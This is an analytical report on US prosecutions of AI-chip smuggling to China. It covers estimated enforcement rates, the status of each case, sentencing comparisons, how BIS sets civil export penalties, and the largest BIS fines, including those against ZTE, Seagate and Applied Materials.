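The best single estimate of recent enforcement is probably between three and four cases a year. It uses a 16-month window, which is short enough to reflect current practice, and leaves out the first case to remove the known bias. But the interval around the estimate runs from about one case a year to almost nine, so six cases are too few to show whether the pace is slow or fast.

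Disputes over what counts as a case matter less, because the resulting rates all lie well inside the first interval in the table. Over the 16 months, treating Houston as three cases would raise the simple rate from 4.5 to 6 a year. Leaving out Atlanta, where the defendants never obtained a chip, would lower it to 3.75. Adding a seventh case, if one has been missed, would make the rate 5.25.

The model's assumptions are also open to question, but the uneven timing of the cases is consistent with a constant rate. Prosecutors announced the New York and Atlanta cases six days apart and then no new case for 190 days. At 4.5 cases a year, any given gap between cases has about a 10 percent chance of lasting 190 days or more. The chance that at least one of the five gaps between the six cases would be that long is about 40 percent.

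The assumption that cases are independent is harder to defend, because a new priority or a shortage of lawyers in the National Security Division could speed up or delay several cases at once. If that happens, the uncertainty is greater than the table shows.

### Why defendants need a wider interval

Seventeen individuals charged in 16 months is about 13 a year. Defendants are not always charged independently. For example, prosecutors charged Ho, Raymond, Li and Chen in the same indictment. Applying the Poisson model directly to individuals therefore gives an interval that is too narrow, 7 to 20 a year.

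The cases have 2, 4, 3, 4, 3 and 1 individual defendants, an average of 2.8. A simple correction is to multiply both ends of the interval for cases, 1.7 to 9.8 a year, by 2.8, which gives about 5 to 28 defendants a year.

The effect of the grouping can also be put as a number. In the Poisson model, the variance of a count (a measure of how much it would vary by chance) equals its expected value, which for the defendants would be about 17. When events come in groups, one estimates the variance by squaring the size of each group and adding the results:

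4 + 16 + 9 + 16 + 9 + 1 = 55

The variance is therefore about three times as large as it would be for 17 unrelated people. The 17 defendants provide about as much information about the rate as five independent events would (17² ÷ 55 = 5.3). Counting people instead of cases makes the sample look bigger but doesn't make the estimate more precise.

Even a range of 5 to 28 is slightly too narrow, because it treats the average of 2.8 as exact. One case with ten defendants would raise the average to almost four. Prosecutors can also add people to an old case, as they did with Shao, so the number of defendants may grow in a period with no new cases.

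### AI chips as a share of all BIS-related indictments

AI-chip cases make up a small part of export enforcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 reports 112 indictments in calendar year 2024 and 162 in 2025. Prosecutors announced no AI-chip cases in 2024 and three in 2025, against nine individuals and one company.

The share for 2025 depends on what BIS means by an indictment. One indictment can name several people, and BIS does not say whether it counts people or documents. The figures also appear under the heading "Indictments and Arrests", so they may include people arrested on a complaint.

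If the 162 are people and companies, and all ten AI-chip defendants are among them, AI chips account for about 6 percent. If the 162 are documents, and each case produced one, the three AI-chip cases account for about 2 percent. If the 162 are only indictments, the share could be as low as 0.6 percent, because the Tampa indictment is the only AI-chip indictment that prosecutors are known to have announced that year. The Los Angeles case began with a complaint, and the Houston announcement covered two complaints and a guilty plea.

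The same BIS report offers some support for the higher figure, because it counts convictions by defendant. It reports 65 convictions for fiscal year 2025, and its appendix lists 63 names and mentions two sealed sentencings. Five people sentenced on the same day over the theft and export of the same military optical devices and gas masks have separate entries. If BIS counts indictments the same way, the AI-chip share for 2025 is nearer 6 percent than 2 percent. This is only an inference, since different staff or databases may have produced the conviction and indictment counts.

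The list of convictions also gives an idea of what the other cases involve. Of the 63 named defendants, 28 had cases involving firearms, gun parts or ammunition, many of them bound for Mexico or the Caribbean. Others had sent aircraft parts to Russia or industrial equipment to Iran. None of the convictions was for smuggling AI chips. The closest were Cadence's, which involved chip-design technology, and Lin Chen's, which involved chipmaking equipment. The mix of new indictments may differ, because people convicted in 2025 had often committed their crimes years earlier.

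### Whether 2025 was an unusual year

Indictments rose by 45 percent between 2024 and 2025, and BIS presents this as evidence of much stronger enforcement under the Trump administration. AI chips can explain only part of the increase, because at most ten of the 50 additional indictments could be of AI-chip defendants.

The choice of unit also affects whether the increase is larger than chance would produce. If each of the 274 indictments in the two years was an independent event, two similar years would typically differ by about 17, the square root of 274. A difference of 50 is three times that, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 370 comparisons.

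If BIS counts people, the evidence is weaker. Suppose its defendants come in groups like those in the AI-chip cases, making the variance about three times as large. Two similar years would then typically differ by about 30, and chance would produce a gap of 50 or more roughly one time in eleven. BIS's other cases may involve smaller groups, since many gun-smuggling defendants appear to have acted with few partners, so the correct figure is probably between these two results.

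BIS also gives only one earlier year, 2024, for comparison. If that year was unusually quiet, the 162 indictments in 2025 could be close to normal. The Disruptive Technology Strike Force's count of 14 cases in its first year cannot serve as another comparison, because it leaves out most of BIS's work. The two BIS totals support the claim that there were more indictments in 2025 than in 2024, but two years are too few to establish a trend or to show that 2025 was a record.

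## What has happened in court

By early December 2026, three of the 17 people charged in the six AI-chip cases had pleaded guilty, as had the only corporate defendant, Hao Global. None of the cases appears to have produced a jury verdict, a dismissal or a prison sentence.

| Case | Defendant | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, 2025 | Geng | Charged, released on bond; no reported outcome |
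| | Yang | Charged; no reported outcome |
| Tampa | Ho, Raymond, Li, Chen | One has pleaded guilty, probably Ho; no reported outcome for the others |
| Houston | Hsu | Pleaded guilty in October 2025; no reported sentence |
| | Hao Global | Pleaded guilty in October 2025; no reported sentence |
| | Yuan, Gong | Pleaded not guilty; trial postponed in June 2026 without a new date |
| New York | Sun | Pleaded guilty in November 2026; sentencing due on 8 September 2027 |
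| | Liaw | Pleaded not guilty; due in court on 3 May 2027 |
| | Chang | At large |
| | Shao | Added to the case in December 2026; no reported plea |
| Atlanta | Zheng, Kelly, English | In custody or surrendered in March 2026; no reported outcome |
| Los Angeles, 2026 | Lui | Indicted and arrested; no reported outcome |

The entries with no reported outcome are the least certain, because prosecutors publicise arrests more than later steps, and a plea or dismissal can appear in a court file without any announcement.

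Three of the 17 people have pleaded guilty, but that is not a conviction rate. Defendants who plead guilty usually finish sooner than those who fight the charges, so the first results in any group of cases tend to be convictions.

### The guilty pleas

Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty in Houston on 10 October 2025, in what Click2Houston (2025) called the first case of its kind. Hsu faces up to ten years in prison for smuggling and five for a second export charge, according to Covering Katy News. The maximum under ECRA is 20 years, so Hsu appears to have avoided an ECRA conviction. The company faces probation and a fine of up to twice what it gained from the crime.

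Hsu agreed to cooperate with the authorities and could receive a shorter sentence in return. He is a naturalised US citizen, and CyberScoop reports that his plea agreement warns he could lose his citizenship and be deported.

The court set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026, but no report of a sentence has appeared. Judges often wait to sentence a cooperating defendant until he has finished helping prosecutors, and the postponed trial of Yuan and Gong could explain a delay. A court may also have sentenced someone without attracting attention. An EconoTimes article mentions "judgments" in the chip cases, and a criminal judgment normally records a sentence, but the article does not identify the defendants.

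In New York, Sun signed a plea agreement on 12 November 2026 and pleaded guilty to four counts. The March indictment had charged him with three, so prosecutors must have added at least one. He is under home detention and must give prosecutors information and testimony if they ask.

Sun would have struggled to persuade a jury that he thought the exports were legal. Prosecutors have a recording from 18 December 2025, the day before a Commerce Department inspection, that allegedly captured him and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers. They also say he answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

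Sun's cooperation matters most for the case against Liaw, who denies the charges. Sun could describe the scheme from the inside, though Liaw's lawyers could tell the jury that Sun has a strong interest in pleasing prosecutors before his own sentencing. Twenty-six days after Sun's agreement, prosecutors unsealed the indictment that added Shao. The timing is consistent with Sun having helped them, but does not prove it.

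The most recent plea is in the Tampa case. Axelbank (2026) reported on 8 December, in *Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips*, that a Tampa man who used a fake real estate office had pleaded guilty to federal export violations. Ho best fits that description, because he lived in Tampa and allegedly controlled Janford Realtor with Li, who lived in California. But Chen also lived in Tampa, so this is not certain.

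### Defendants who have not pleaded guilty

Chang has been a fugitive since prosecutors announced the New York case, according to The Washington Times (2026). Prosecutors say he lives in Taiwan, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. His case could stay open for years regardless of how strong the evidence is.

Shao's position is less clear. According to International Business Times' *Smuggling of Nvidia Chips by Megaspeed* (2026), a co-defendant once introduced him as Megaspeed's chief financial officer, but he also runs a Chinese electronics company that the indictment does not name. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed itself.

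In the first Los Angeles case, a judge released Geng on a $250,000 bond in August 2025 and scheduled a hearing on whether to keep Yang in custody. The Justice Department said both were due back on 11 September for arraignment, when defendants formally answer the charges. Neither prosecutors nor the press appears to have reported an outcome since.

The Atlanta case also had little public activity after the arrests. Help Net Security's *Mission to smuggle $170 million worth of AI tech to China collapsed* reports that the FBI arrested Zheng on 22 March 2026 and that Kelly and English surrendered three days later. Prosecutors normally have 30 days after an arrest to obtain an indictment, but here they had until June, so they must have obtained extra time. This often happens while the two sides discuss a plea.

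The three men never received any chips, but that is not a defence to conspiracy, because the crime is the agreement itself. Prosecutors are using a message allegedly sent by Zheng as evidence against him. When Kelly said they had already told other people about the customers in China, Zheng replied that "no one can hold it as evidence against us", according to court records quoted by Fortune.

### The Houston dispute over White House records

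Yuan and Gong came closest to a trial. Their jury trial was due to start on 15 June 2026 but did not go ahead as planned, partly because of a dispute about President Trump's China policy.

The dispute arose because, hours after the Justice Department announced the case, Trump said he would let approved customers in China buy the H200, one of the two chip models involved.

Lawyers for one of the men argued that more information about Trump's discussions with Nvidia and China might prove their client innocent, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). They sought it through discovery, in which prosecutors must give the defence certain evidence before trial, including evidence the prosecution team holds that could help the defendant. That team usually consists of the prosecutors and the agencies that investigated the case, so the defence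 had to show why it should include the White House.

The defence answered that Trump controlled the Justice Department so tightly that his own actions were open to discovery. In early June, Senior Judge Kenneth Hoyt ruled for the defence, but on grounds that would apply to any president. He wrote that the president and the department together form "the arm or branch of the government that prosecutes" defendants.

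Hoyt ordered prosecutors to examine all presidential statements, "published or unpublished", for any policy that affected enforcement of the laws in the case, even "tangentially". He did not make clear which internal documents they had to hand over. He had already indicated that failing to produce the material would justify dismissing the case.

The Justice Department asked Hoyt to reconsider, arguing that the communications were privileged, meaning that the law protected their confidentiality. Late on 15 June, he changed his mind in one paragraph at the end of an order delaying the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). He accepted that prosecutors had met their obligations without producing non-public White House communications.

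The reversal removed the immediate threat of dismissal, but it did not stop the defence from telling a jury about the policy change. Other questions still had to be settled before a trial.

### What the policy change has to do with wilfulness

ECRA punishes only willful violations, so a defendant who honestly but wrongly believed the government had allowed the exports would have a defence.

This defence is difficult in Houston because agents arrested Yuan on 28 November 2025 and Gong on 3 December, before Trump made his announcement on 8 December. Neither man could have relied on the announcement during the alleged smuggling. Private White House discussions also do not show what the men believed, unless someone had told them about those discussions.

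If the records had shown that the president had already lifted the licence requirement, the exports might have been legal whatever the defendants believed. Prosecutors say he had not lifted it and that the exports were still unlicensed at the time of the alleged scheme. Trump's announcement did not remove the requirement either.

Liz Cannon, who used to supervise export cases at the Justice Department, told Bloomberg Tax that prosecutors might need testimony from a Commerce Department official who handles export licences. The official could tell the jury that Trump's remarks did not change the rules in force at the time. The testimony would establish whether the chips needed a licence, but not what the defendants knew.

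To show that defendants knew their exports were illegal, prosecutors have evidence of concealment, since people who believe an export is legal have little reason to hide where it is going. Gong allegedly had workers put false labels on the chips, and the Justice Department alleges that Yuan agreed to tell inspectors not to say that the goods were going to China.

Wilfulness also matters more for Yuan than for Gong, at least under the original complaints, because only Yuan faced an ECRA charge. Bloomberg Tax does not say which man's lawyers asked for the records.

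The policy change may hurt the prosecution more by influencing jurors. Prosecutors presented the case as vital to national security, and the defence can point out that the government has since agreed to sell the same chips to China. Aaron Zelinsky, another former national security prosecutor, said the government was "sending mixed messages" about how important the controls are. This inconsistency is not a legal defence, but a jury must be unanimous to convict, so one doubtful juror could prevent a conviction.

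Cannon also thought the argument about Trump's role could come up again. She said it was not entirely surprising that a court would count the White House as part of the prosecution team, because the administration had so publicly directed the Justice Department. Defendants in the other chip cases could make the same argument, and Hoyt's reversal does not bind the judges who would hear it.

### Prison terms in other export cases

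There is no known sentence in an AI-chip case, so the obvious comparison is with other crimes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) investigates. BIS reports that its investigations led to the conviction of 65 individuals and companies in the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2025. Their prison terms totaled 2,668 months, an average of about 41 months per defendant.

That average is a poor guide to the sentence a chip smuggler will receive. None of the 65 was convicted of smuggling AI chips, and Hsu pleaded guilty ten days after the fiscal year ended. Many of the longest terms were for other kinds of crime, such as 168 months for trafficking guns to the Dominican Republic and 192 months in a case that included cocaine trafficking.

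One prison sentence also raises the average considerably. John Walker received 405 months, almost 34 years, for a fraud involving helicopter parts sent to the Philippines. His sentence makes up 15 percent of the total prison time, and without it the average falls to about 35 months.

The average also depends on who is counted. The 65 include at least three companies, which cannot go to prison, and 11 people who received only probation or home confinement. The 47 named people with a stated prison term received an average of about 56 months, but the median for all 60 named individuals is about 26 months.

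A closer comparison is with people convicted under ECRA, the statute in most of the chip cases. BIS's list has seven:

| Defendant | What the case involved | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Patsulya | Aircraft parts to Russia | 70 months |
| Goltsev | Drone and missile components to Russia | 40 months |
| Yermolenko | Electronic test equipment to Russia | 30 months |
| Besedin | Aircraft parts to Russia | 24 months |
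| Senbol | Air Force technical data to a foreign national | 15 months |
| Bogonikolos | Electronic test equipment to Russia | 15 months (time served) |
| Bohmerwald | Accelerometers to Hong Kong | None (two years of probation) |

These seven prison terms averaged about 28 months, and even the longest was less than a third of the 20-year maximum. Headlines about new arrests usually give that maximum, which is the legal limit for one count and not a prediction of the sentence. *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Uko, 2026) did this for Lui.

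Sentences in cases involving chip technology also vary widely. Lin Chen received four months for sending chipmaking equipment to a restricted Chinese company. In an older case, described in the Justice Department's *Electrical Engineer Sentenced to More Than Five Years in Prison*, a California man received 63 months for a scheme to export chips with military uses to China. The judge also ordered him to pay $362,698 to the tax authorities, which suggests that the sentence covered more than the exports.

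AI-chip sentences could well be longer than most of these, because the sums are much larger. Bohmerwald forfeited $10,000 and Patsulya about $4.6 million, while Hsu admitted exporting or trying to export at least $160 million in chips. But Hsu and Sun have agreed to cooperate, which may shorten their terms. If theirs are the first sentences to become public, they could make the usual punishment for chip smuggling look lighter than it is.

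### Seizures, forfeitures and fines

The government has already taken property in the chip cases. In Houston, it seized more than $50 million worth of GPUs, which is separate from the $50 million or more that Hsu and Hao Global received from China. The $1 million that the smugglers paid to recover their missing chips went to a government-controlled account, according to The Wire China. In the New York case, two accounts at Taiwan's Taishin Bank are frozen.

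The government becomes the owner of seized or frozen property only through forfeiture, and no forfeiture order in an AI-chip case appears to be public.

A few defendants account for much of BIS's totals for other cases. Criminal fines in fiscal 2025 came to about $84 million, of which Cadence Design Systems owed $78.5 million, or 93 percent. Forfeitures came to about $81.5 million, and Walker's share was $70.2 million, or 86 percent.

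BIS reports that criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution rose from $6 million in calendar year 2024 to $216 million in 2025, and presents the increase as evidence of tougher enforcement. About $149 million of the 2025 total came from the same two cases, Cadence's fine and Walker's forfeiture, neither of which involved AI chips. One large chip case could raise a future year's total in a similar way. If a court ordered the forfeiture of the $50 million in GPUs seized in Houston, that forfeiture would be larger than every one on the fiscal 2025 list except Walker's.

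## How BIS sets a civil penalty

Congress caps civil fines for export violations, and BIS has published guidelines for choosing an amount below the cap when it settles a case. Under the guidelines, the fine depends mainly on the value of the goods, the seriousness of the violation and whether the company reported itself.

### The legal ceiling

The maximum civil penalty for each violation is $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The maximum therefore exceeds $374,474 only when the transaction is worth more than $187,237. Congress originally set the fixed sum at $300,000, according to BIS's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024).

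Because the ceiling applies to each violation separately, the maximum fine for the same total value of sales can vary with the number of shipments. One illegal shipment worth $1 million has a ceiling of $2 million, while ten worth $100,000 each have a combined ceiling of about $3.7 million.

For AI chips, the maximum penalty will usually be twice the transaction's value. The servers in Lui's alleged order of January 2024 cost about $280,000 each, so twice the value of even one server would exceed the fixed dollar limit. If BIS treated the whole $7.6 million order as one violation, the maximum penalty would be about $15.2 million.

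The penalty also depends on how many violations BIS charges. An exporter who misclassifies a product can commit three violations with one shipment, by exporting it without a licence and making two false statements in the export filing. BIS generally charges only the most serious violation in each transaction if the company settles early, but it can charge all of them if settlement talks fail, which gives companies a strong reason to settle.

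### The base penalty

BIS's penalty guidelines are in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766* of the EAR. Many violations never lead to a fine. For an isolated mistake, BIS often closes the case with no action or a warning letter. For a somewhat more serious violation that did no serious harm to national security, it can require training or other compliance measures instead of a fine.

If BIS wants to impose a fine, it first calculates a base penalty. This depends partly on whether the case is "egregious", meaning a particularly serious violation that calls for a strong response. The director of the Office of Export Enforcement decides this, looking mainly at whether the company acted wilfully or recklessly, what its managers knew, and how far the violation harmed the aims of the export controls. The base penalty also depends on whether the company reported the violation to BIS on its own initiative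 (a "voluntary self-disclosure").

| | Not egregious | Egregious |
|---|---|---|
| Company disclosed the violation | Up to half the transaction value | Up to half the legal ceiling |
| Company did not disclose it | Up to the full transaction value | Up to the legal ceiling |

For a large transaction, the highest possible base therefore ranges from half the value of the goods to twice their value.

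These amounts date from September 2024. Before then, BIS capped the base penalty in non-egregious cases at $125,000 per violation if the company had disclosed it and $250,000 if it had not. A company that disclosed an illegal $100 million sale faced a base penalty of at most $125,000, compared with $50 million under the current guidelines. BIS said the old caps made some fines too small to deter violations or to persuade companies to spend enough on compliance. The 2024 text was still in force in late August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766*.

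### What raises or lowers the fine

BIS then adjusts the base penalty for the circumstances, but the fine cannot exceed the legal maximum. Concealment, earlier warnings and the involvement of senior managers can raise the fine. So can a deliberate decision not to report a significant violation, a factor BIS added in 2024.

A company can lower its fine by stopping the exports quickly, fixing the cause or giving investigators exceptional help. The fine can also be lower if BIS would probably have granted a licence for the export. Other factors, such as the company's record and the quality of its compliance programme, can raise or lower the fine. BIS may also accept a smaller civil fine from a company that is paying a large criminal fine, or seek a larger civil fine where there is no criminal penalty.

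The guidelines used to give percentages for some of these adjustments, including a reduction of up to 25 percent for a first offence. BIS removed the percentages in 2024 because companies had come to expect particular discounts. The change gave BIS more freedom and made its fines harder to predict.

Disclosure halves the maximum base penalty, so a company that looks only at the base penalty gains by disclosing if it thinks BIS has a better than even chance of finding the violation anyway. If hiding the violation would also make the case egregious, the fine for a large transaction could be four times the fine after disclosure, and more than a one-in-four chance of discovery would be enough to make disclosure worthwhile.

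### Three fines compared

The ratio of fine to transaction value differed widely across three recent settlements. BIS's orders do not show how it calculated the fines, but they list the value of every shipment, so readers can calculate the maximum fine in each case.

| Company | Value of goods | Fine | Fine as share of value | Legal ceiling | Fine as share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | $126.3 million | $252.5 million | 200% | $252.5 million | 100% |
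| Bosch | $72.4 million | $36.2 million | 50% | About $160 million | 23% |
| Exyte | $2.85 million | $1.5 million | 53% | About $8.4 million | 18% |

Applied Materials, a US maker of chipmaking equipment, paid the maximum penalty the law allowed, $252,500,300. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* covers 56 actual or attempted shipments, each worth more than $1 million, so the maximum was twice their total value of $126,250,150.

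The base could not have exceeded $126 million in a non-egregious case, so BIS must have either treated the case as egregious or doubled the base because of aggravating factors. The facts fit either explanation. BIS had told the company by letter that sales to the customer needed a licence, and senior executives backed the arrangement that BIS later found illegal. The order includes no credit for self-disclosure, which could have halved the base. BIS also had no criminal fine to take into account, because the Justice Department closed its investigation without action, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026).

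Bosch, the German engineering group, reported its own violations. BIS's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026) sets a fine of $36,184,680, which is, to the dollar, half of the $72,369,361 in sales. Half is the highest base penalty for a case that is disclosed and not egregious, so BIS probably put Bosch in that category and made no further net adjustment. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes a 50 percent reduction in the penalty calculation.

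Bosch's sensors and software were less sensitive exports than chipmaking equipment, and the company blamed mistakes by its compliance staff. But suppliers had warned Bosch several times that the sales might be illegal. BIS could have cited those warnings to argue for a higher fine, so Bosch's disclosure and cooperation probably helped the company considerably.

Exyte, a German company that designs and builds factories, also disclosed its violations. BIS's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH* imposed a $1.5 million fine, about $75,000 more than half the value of the goods. BIS may have added a little for aggravating factors, or the two sides may have agreed on a round number.

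The fixed sum raises the maximum penalty in Exyte's case because most of the shipments were small. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Imposes Administrative Penalty on German Company* (2026) puts the maximum at $5.7 million, twice the total value of the 13 shipments. But ten of them were each worth less than $187,237, half the fixed sum, so the limit for each of those was $374,474. Those ten limits plus twice the value of the other three shipments come to about $8.4 million.

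The 2024 revision made a large difference to the two disclosed cases. Assuming neither case was egregious, the old caps would have limited the base penalty to about $7.6 million for Bosch and $600,000 for Exyte. The caps would have helped Applied Materials only if BIS had decided that its case was not egregious.

### Suspended payments, audits and denial orders

A settlement can let a company postpone part of its fine, or avoid paying that part if it meets certain conditions during a probation period. BIS may agree to this if the company cannot afford the full amount. Until 2024, BIS could also let a company spend part of a suspended fine on improving its compliance programme, but it now expects companies to pay for such improvements themselves.

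Bosch's settlement suspends $3.6 million for a different reason: to avoid charging the company twice. In the Department of Justice's *Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026), prosecutors agreed not to pursue criminal charges if Bosch gave up its $11.4 million in pre-tax profit from the sales. They counted $7.8 million of the BIS fine towards that sum, leaving $3.6 million for Bosch to pay. BIS agreed to count that payment towards its own fine. Bosch's total bill was therefore $36.2 million, including the profit it gave up.

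Applied Materials had to pay its whole fine within 30 days. It must also carry out two internal audits of its exports of chipmaking equipment to China, covering 2026 and 2027, and send BIS the results.

BIS imposed a three-year denial of export privileges to enforce these terms, but suspended it. A denial order bars a company from any transaction involving US exports subject to the EAR, and bars others from exporting such goods to it. Even servicing the company's equipment can be illegal. If Applied Materials misses the payment or an audit deadline, BIS can activate the order and revoke the company's licences. This is a serious threat because the company earned about 90 percent of its revenue outside the United States when the violations took place.

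The terms for the other two companies were lighter. Bosch risks a one-year denial order if it fails to pay. Exyte had 75 days to pay and could lose its export licences if it did not, but its order requires no audits.

### Whether higher fines would deter

David Peters, BIS's head of enforcement, wants Congress to raise the maximum penalty. In his written testimony to a House subcommittee, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026), he said the current fines "are not enough to punish and deter bad actors" or to make companies take compliance seriously. He compared the fixed sum of about $374,000 with the roughly $1.2 million per violation that the Arms Export Control Act allows for illegal exports of military goods.

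If Congress raised the fixed sum to $1.2 million and kept the alternative of twice the transaction value, the ceiling would rise only for transactions worth less than $600,000. The ceiling on Exyte's penalty would roughly double, to $17.8 million, but Applied Materials' would stay the same. A higher ceiling would not change the base penalty in cases that are not egregious, because that penalty depends on the transaction value. Congress would have to raise the multiple above two to increase fines in large and serious cases.

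A fine of twice the value of illegal sales can be too small to deter a company that is unlikely to be caught. Suppose a company makes a 16 percent profit on illegal sales, as Bosch did, and cares only about money. Breaking the law is profitable on average if the chance of getting caught is below 8 percent, because 8 percent of a fine worth 200 percent of the sales equals the 16 percent profit. Raising the maximum fine to four times the value would lower that threshold to 4 percent. Catching twice as many violators would reduce the company's expected profit as much as doubling the fine.

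Applied Materials' finances also support Peters's view. The company believed that losing all its business with the Chinese customer would cost it more than $1 billion a year. The maximum fine was about a quarter of that, and about 1 percent of the company's revenue in fiscal 2022. The comparison is imperfect because not all of the $1 billion was profit and the illegal shipments were only part of the business at risk. Still, a large company could treat a fine of that size as a cost of keeping an important customer.

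The best argument against higher fines is that many companies break the rules by mistake. A company that does not know it needs a licence will not compare the profit with the fine. Exyte did not realise that the rules covered deliveries between two companies inside China. Kharon, a firm that researches trade risks, reports that companies outside the United States may easily overlook such rules. Applied Materials wrongly thought that finishing its equipment in South Korea made it foreign-made, and the law firm ArentFox Schiff says the case leaves significant questions about goods assembled abroad from US components. Clearer rules might prevent some of these violations at less cost.

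But larger fines could reduce mistakes by giving companies a reason to hire people who understand the rules. Bosch had more than 400,000 employees, yet for most of the period only one person on its US team worked mainly on US export controls. It added 66 people to its compliance staff after discovering the violations. This is probably the strongest argument for higher fines on ordinary companies. However, Peters's testimony includes no evidence of how much more they would spend on compliance if the maximum fine rose.

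Higher fines could also discourage companies from disclosing violations if they doubt that BIS will treat them leniently. Exyte reported itself and still paid more than half the value of the goods. Doubling every fine would double what a company saves by disclosing, but it would also double the fine it is certain to pay if it does. A company that thought BIS was unlikely to discover its violation would then have more reason not to report it.

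Civil fines may not deter smugglers who use front companies. A company such as Janford Realtor, which prosecutors say existed to hide exports, may have few assets left by the time BIS fines it. Its owners have more to fear from prison and from losing the chips.

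## The largest BIS penalties and what they were for

BIS's largest known fines were for selling telecommunications equipment, disk drives, chipmaking machines, chip-design tools and sensors. None was for AI accelerators, and BIS is not known to have imposed an administrative penalty of any size for diverting them, although the controls on them date from October 2022.

| Company | Date | Goods | Recipient | Penalty | Part suspended |
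|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE | March 2017, replaced in June 2018 | Telecommunications equipment | Iran and North Korea | $1.761 billion | $400 million |
| Seagate | April 2023 | Hard disk drives | Huawei | $300 million | None reported |
| Applied Materials | February 2026 | Chipmaking equipment | SMIC | $252.5 million | None |
| Cadence Design Systems | July 2025 | Chip-design software and hardware | A Chinese defence university | $95.3 million | $47.7 million |
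| Bosch | June 2026 | Sensors and car software | Huawei | $36.2 million | $3.6 million |

Bosch's place in the ranking is the least certain because an older fine from a settlement with several agencies could be larger. The ranking is also less certain for the months after June 2026.

### ZTE and the broken settlement

ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, admitted 380 violations in March 2017. It had conspired for years to build and run networks in Iran with US equipment, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018). It had also shipped equipment to North Korea and misled investigators. BIS fined ZTE $661 million, a record at the time, and ZTE paid $361 million of it that May.

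A year later, ZTE told BIS that it had lied about disciplining 39 employees involved in the violations. The company had given bonuses to employees it claimed to have punished. On 15 April 2018 BIS activated a denial order that cut ZTE off from US exports.

In June ZTE agreed to a new settlement to get the ban lifted. It paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow (an account that BIS can draw on if ZTE breaks the terms) and replaced its entire board. For ten years, it also had to accept a compliance team chosen by the Commerce Department. BIS's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) puts the total civil penalty at $1.761 billion, made up of the $361 million from 2017, the $1 billion and the $400 million.

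About four-fifths of BIS's largest penalty came from its second settlement with ZTE, reached after ZTE broke the first, so the total is a poor guide to what BIS would fine a company for illegal exports alone.

### Sales to Huawei by Seagate and Bosch

Seagate and Bosch both broke the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods made outside the United States. BIS put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, on its Entity List in May 2019. In August 2020 it extended the listing's licence requirement to foreign-made goods for Huawei if the factory relied on certain US technology.

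Seagate was one of only three companies in the world that could make hard disk drives. The other two publicly stopped selling them to Huawei, but Seagate announced that it would continue and became Huawei's only supplier. BIS (2023) describes 429 violations between August 2020 and September 2021, involving about 7.4 million drives worth $1.1 billion. Seagate also repeatedly extended credit to Huawei, for a total of more than $1 billion.

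Seagate's $300 million fine was 27 percent of the value of the drives it sold. The legal maximum was at least $2.2 billion, which is more than ZTE was fined. BIS said the fine was more than twice its estimate of Seagate's net profit on the sales, so that estimate was less than $150 million.

Bosch's violations were smaller and lasted longer. BIS counted 109 violations between September 2020 and September 2024. Two of Bosch's German subsidiaries sold security software for cars and motion and pressure sensors of the kind used in phones to Huawei. Bosch made most of the sensor models on machines based on US technology.

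The mistake began in August 2020, when a compliance employee wrongly told the sensor subsidiary that the new Huawei rule did not affect products with less than 25 percent US content. The Huawei rule concerns the equipment and technology used to make a product, and the 25 percent threshold comes from a different rule about the parts inside it.

In June 2023 a potential supplier told Bosch's sensor subsidiary that it needed authorisation to sell products containing the supplier's parts to Huawei, and also told it about Seagate's $300 million fine. Bosch's violations continued for another 15 months. This is only one case, but it suggests that a very large fine may have little effect on other companies that do not think the rule applies to them.

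### Chip technology from Applied Materials and Cadence

Applied Materials sold ion implanters without a licence to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, which BIS added to the Entity List in December 2020. Ion implanters fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. Applied Materials partly built the machines in the United States, then finished them at its South Korean subsidiary and shipped them to SMIC. According to BIS (2026), the compliance employees and senior executives responsible for the shipments no longer work for the company.

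Cadence sold its tools to China's National University of Defense Technology, which was on the Entity List and bought them under the name Central South CAD Center. In 57 of the 61 violations listed in its annual report, the Bureau of Industry and Security accused Cadence of acting with knowledge of a violation. Cadence's fine of $95.3 million was 210 percent of the tools' $45.3 million value. As in Exyte's case, the fixed sum for small transactions can raise the maximum fine above twice the total value of the sales.

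Both fines were very high relative to the value of the goods, unlike Seagate's. Fisher-Owens, an export-controls specialist interviewed by Kharon, thought BIS had used the Applied Materials case to show that it would seek a high penalty when there was "no real mitigation", and that the amount reflected a belief that big companies take little notice of small fines.

### What counts as a record

News reports and law firms have called several different BIS fines the largest, partly because ZTE's penalty can be measured in at least five ways:

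| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $361 million | What ZTE paid BIS in 2017 |
| $661 million | BIS's 2017 fine, including the suspended part |
| $892 million | What ZTE paid all US agencies under the 2017 settlement |
| $1.4 billion | The 2018 settlement, including the $400 million in escrow |
| $1.761 billion | BIS's whole civil penalty from both years |

The $661 million should not be added to the $1.761 billion, because both include the $361 million that ZTE paid in 2017.

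ZTE's 2017 settlement was joint. International Trade Insights' *Commerce Strikes Deal with Chinese Telecom Company ZTE* (2018) notes that the money went to several government agencies. BIS could therefore exclude ZTE when it called Seagate's fine its largest "standalone" penalty, meaning one not part of a joint settlement.

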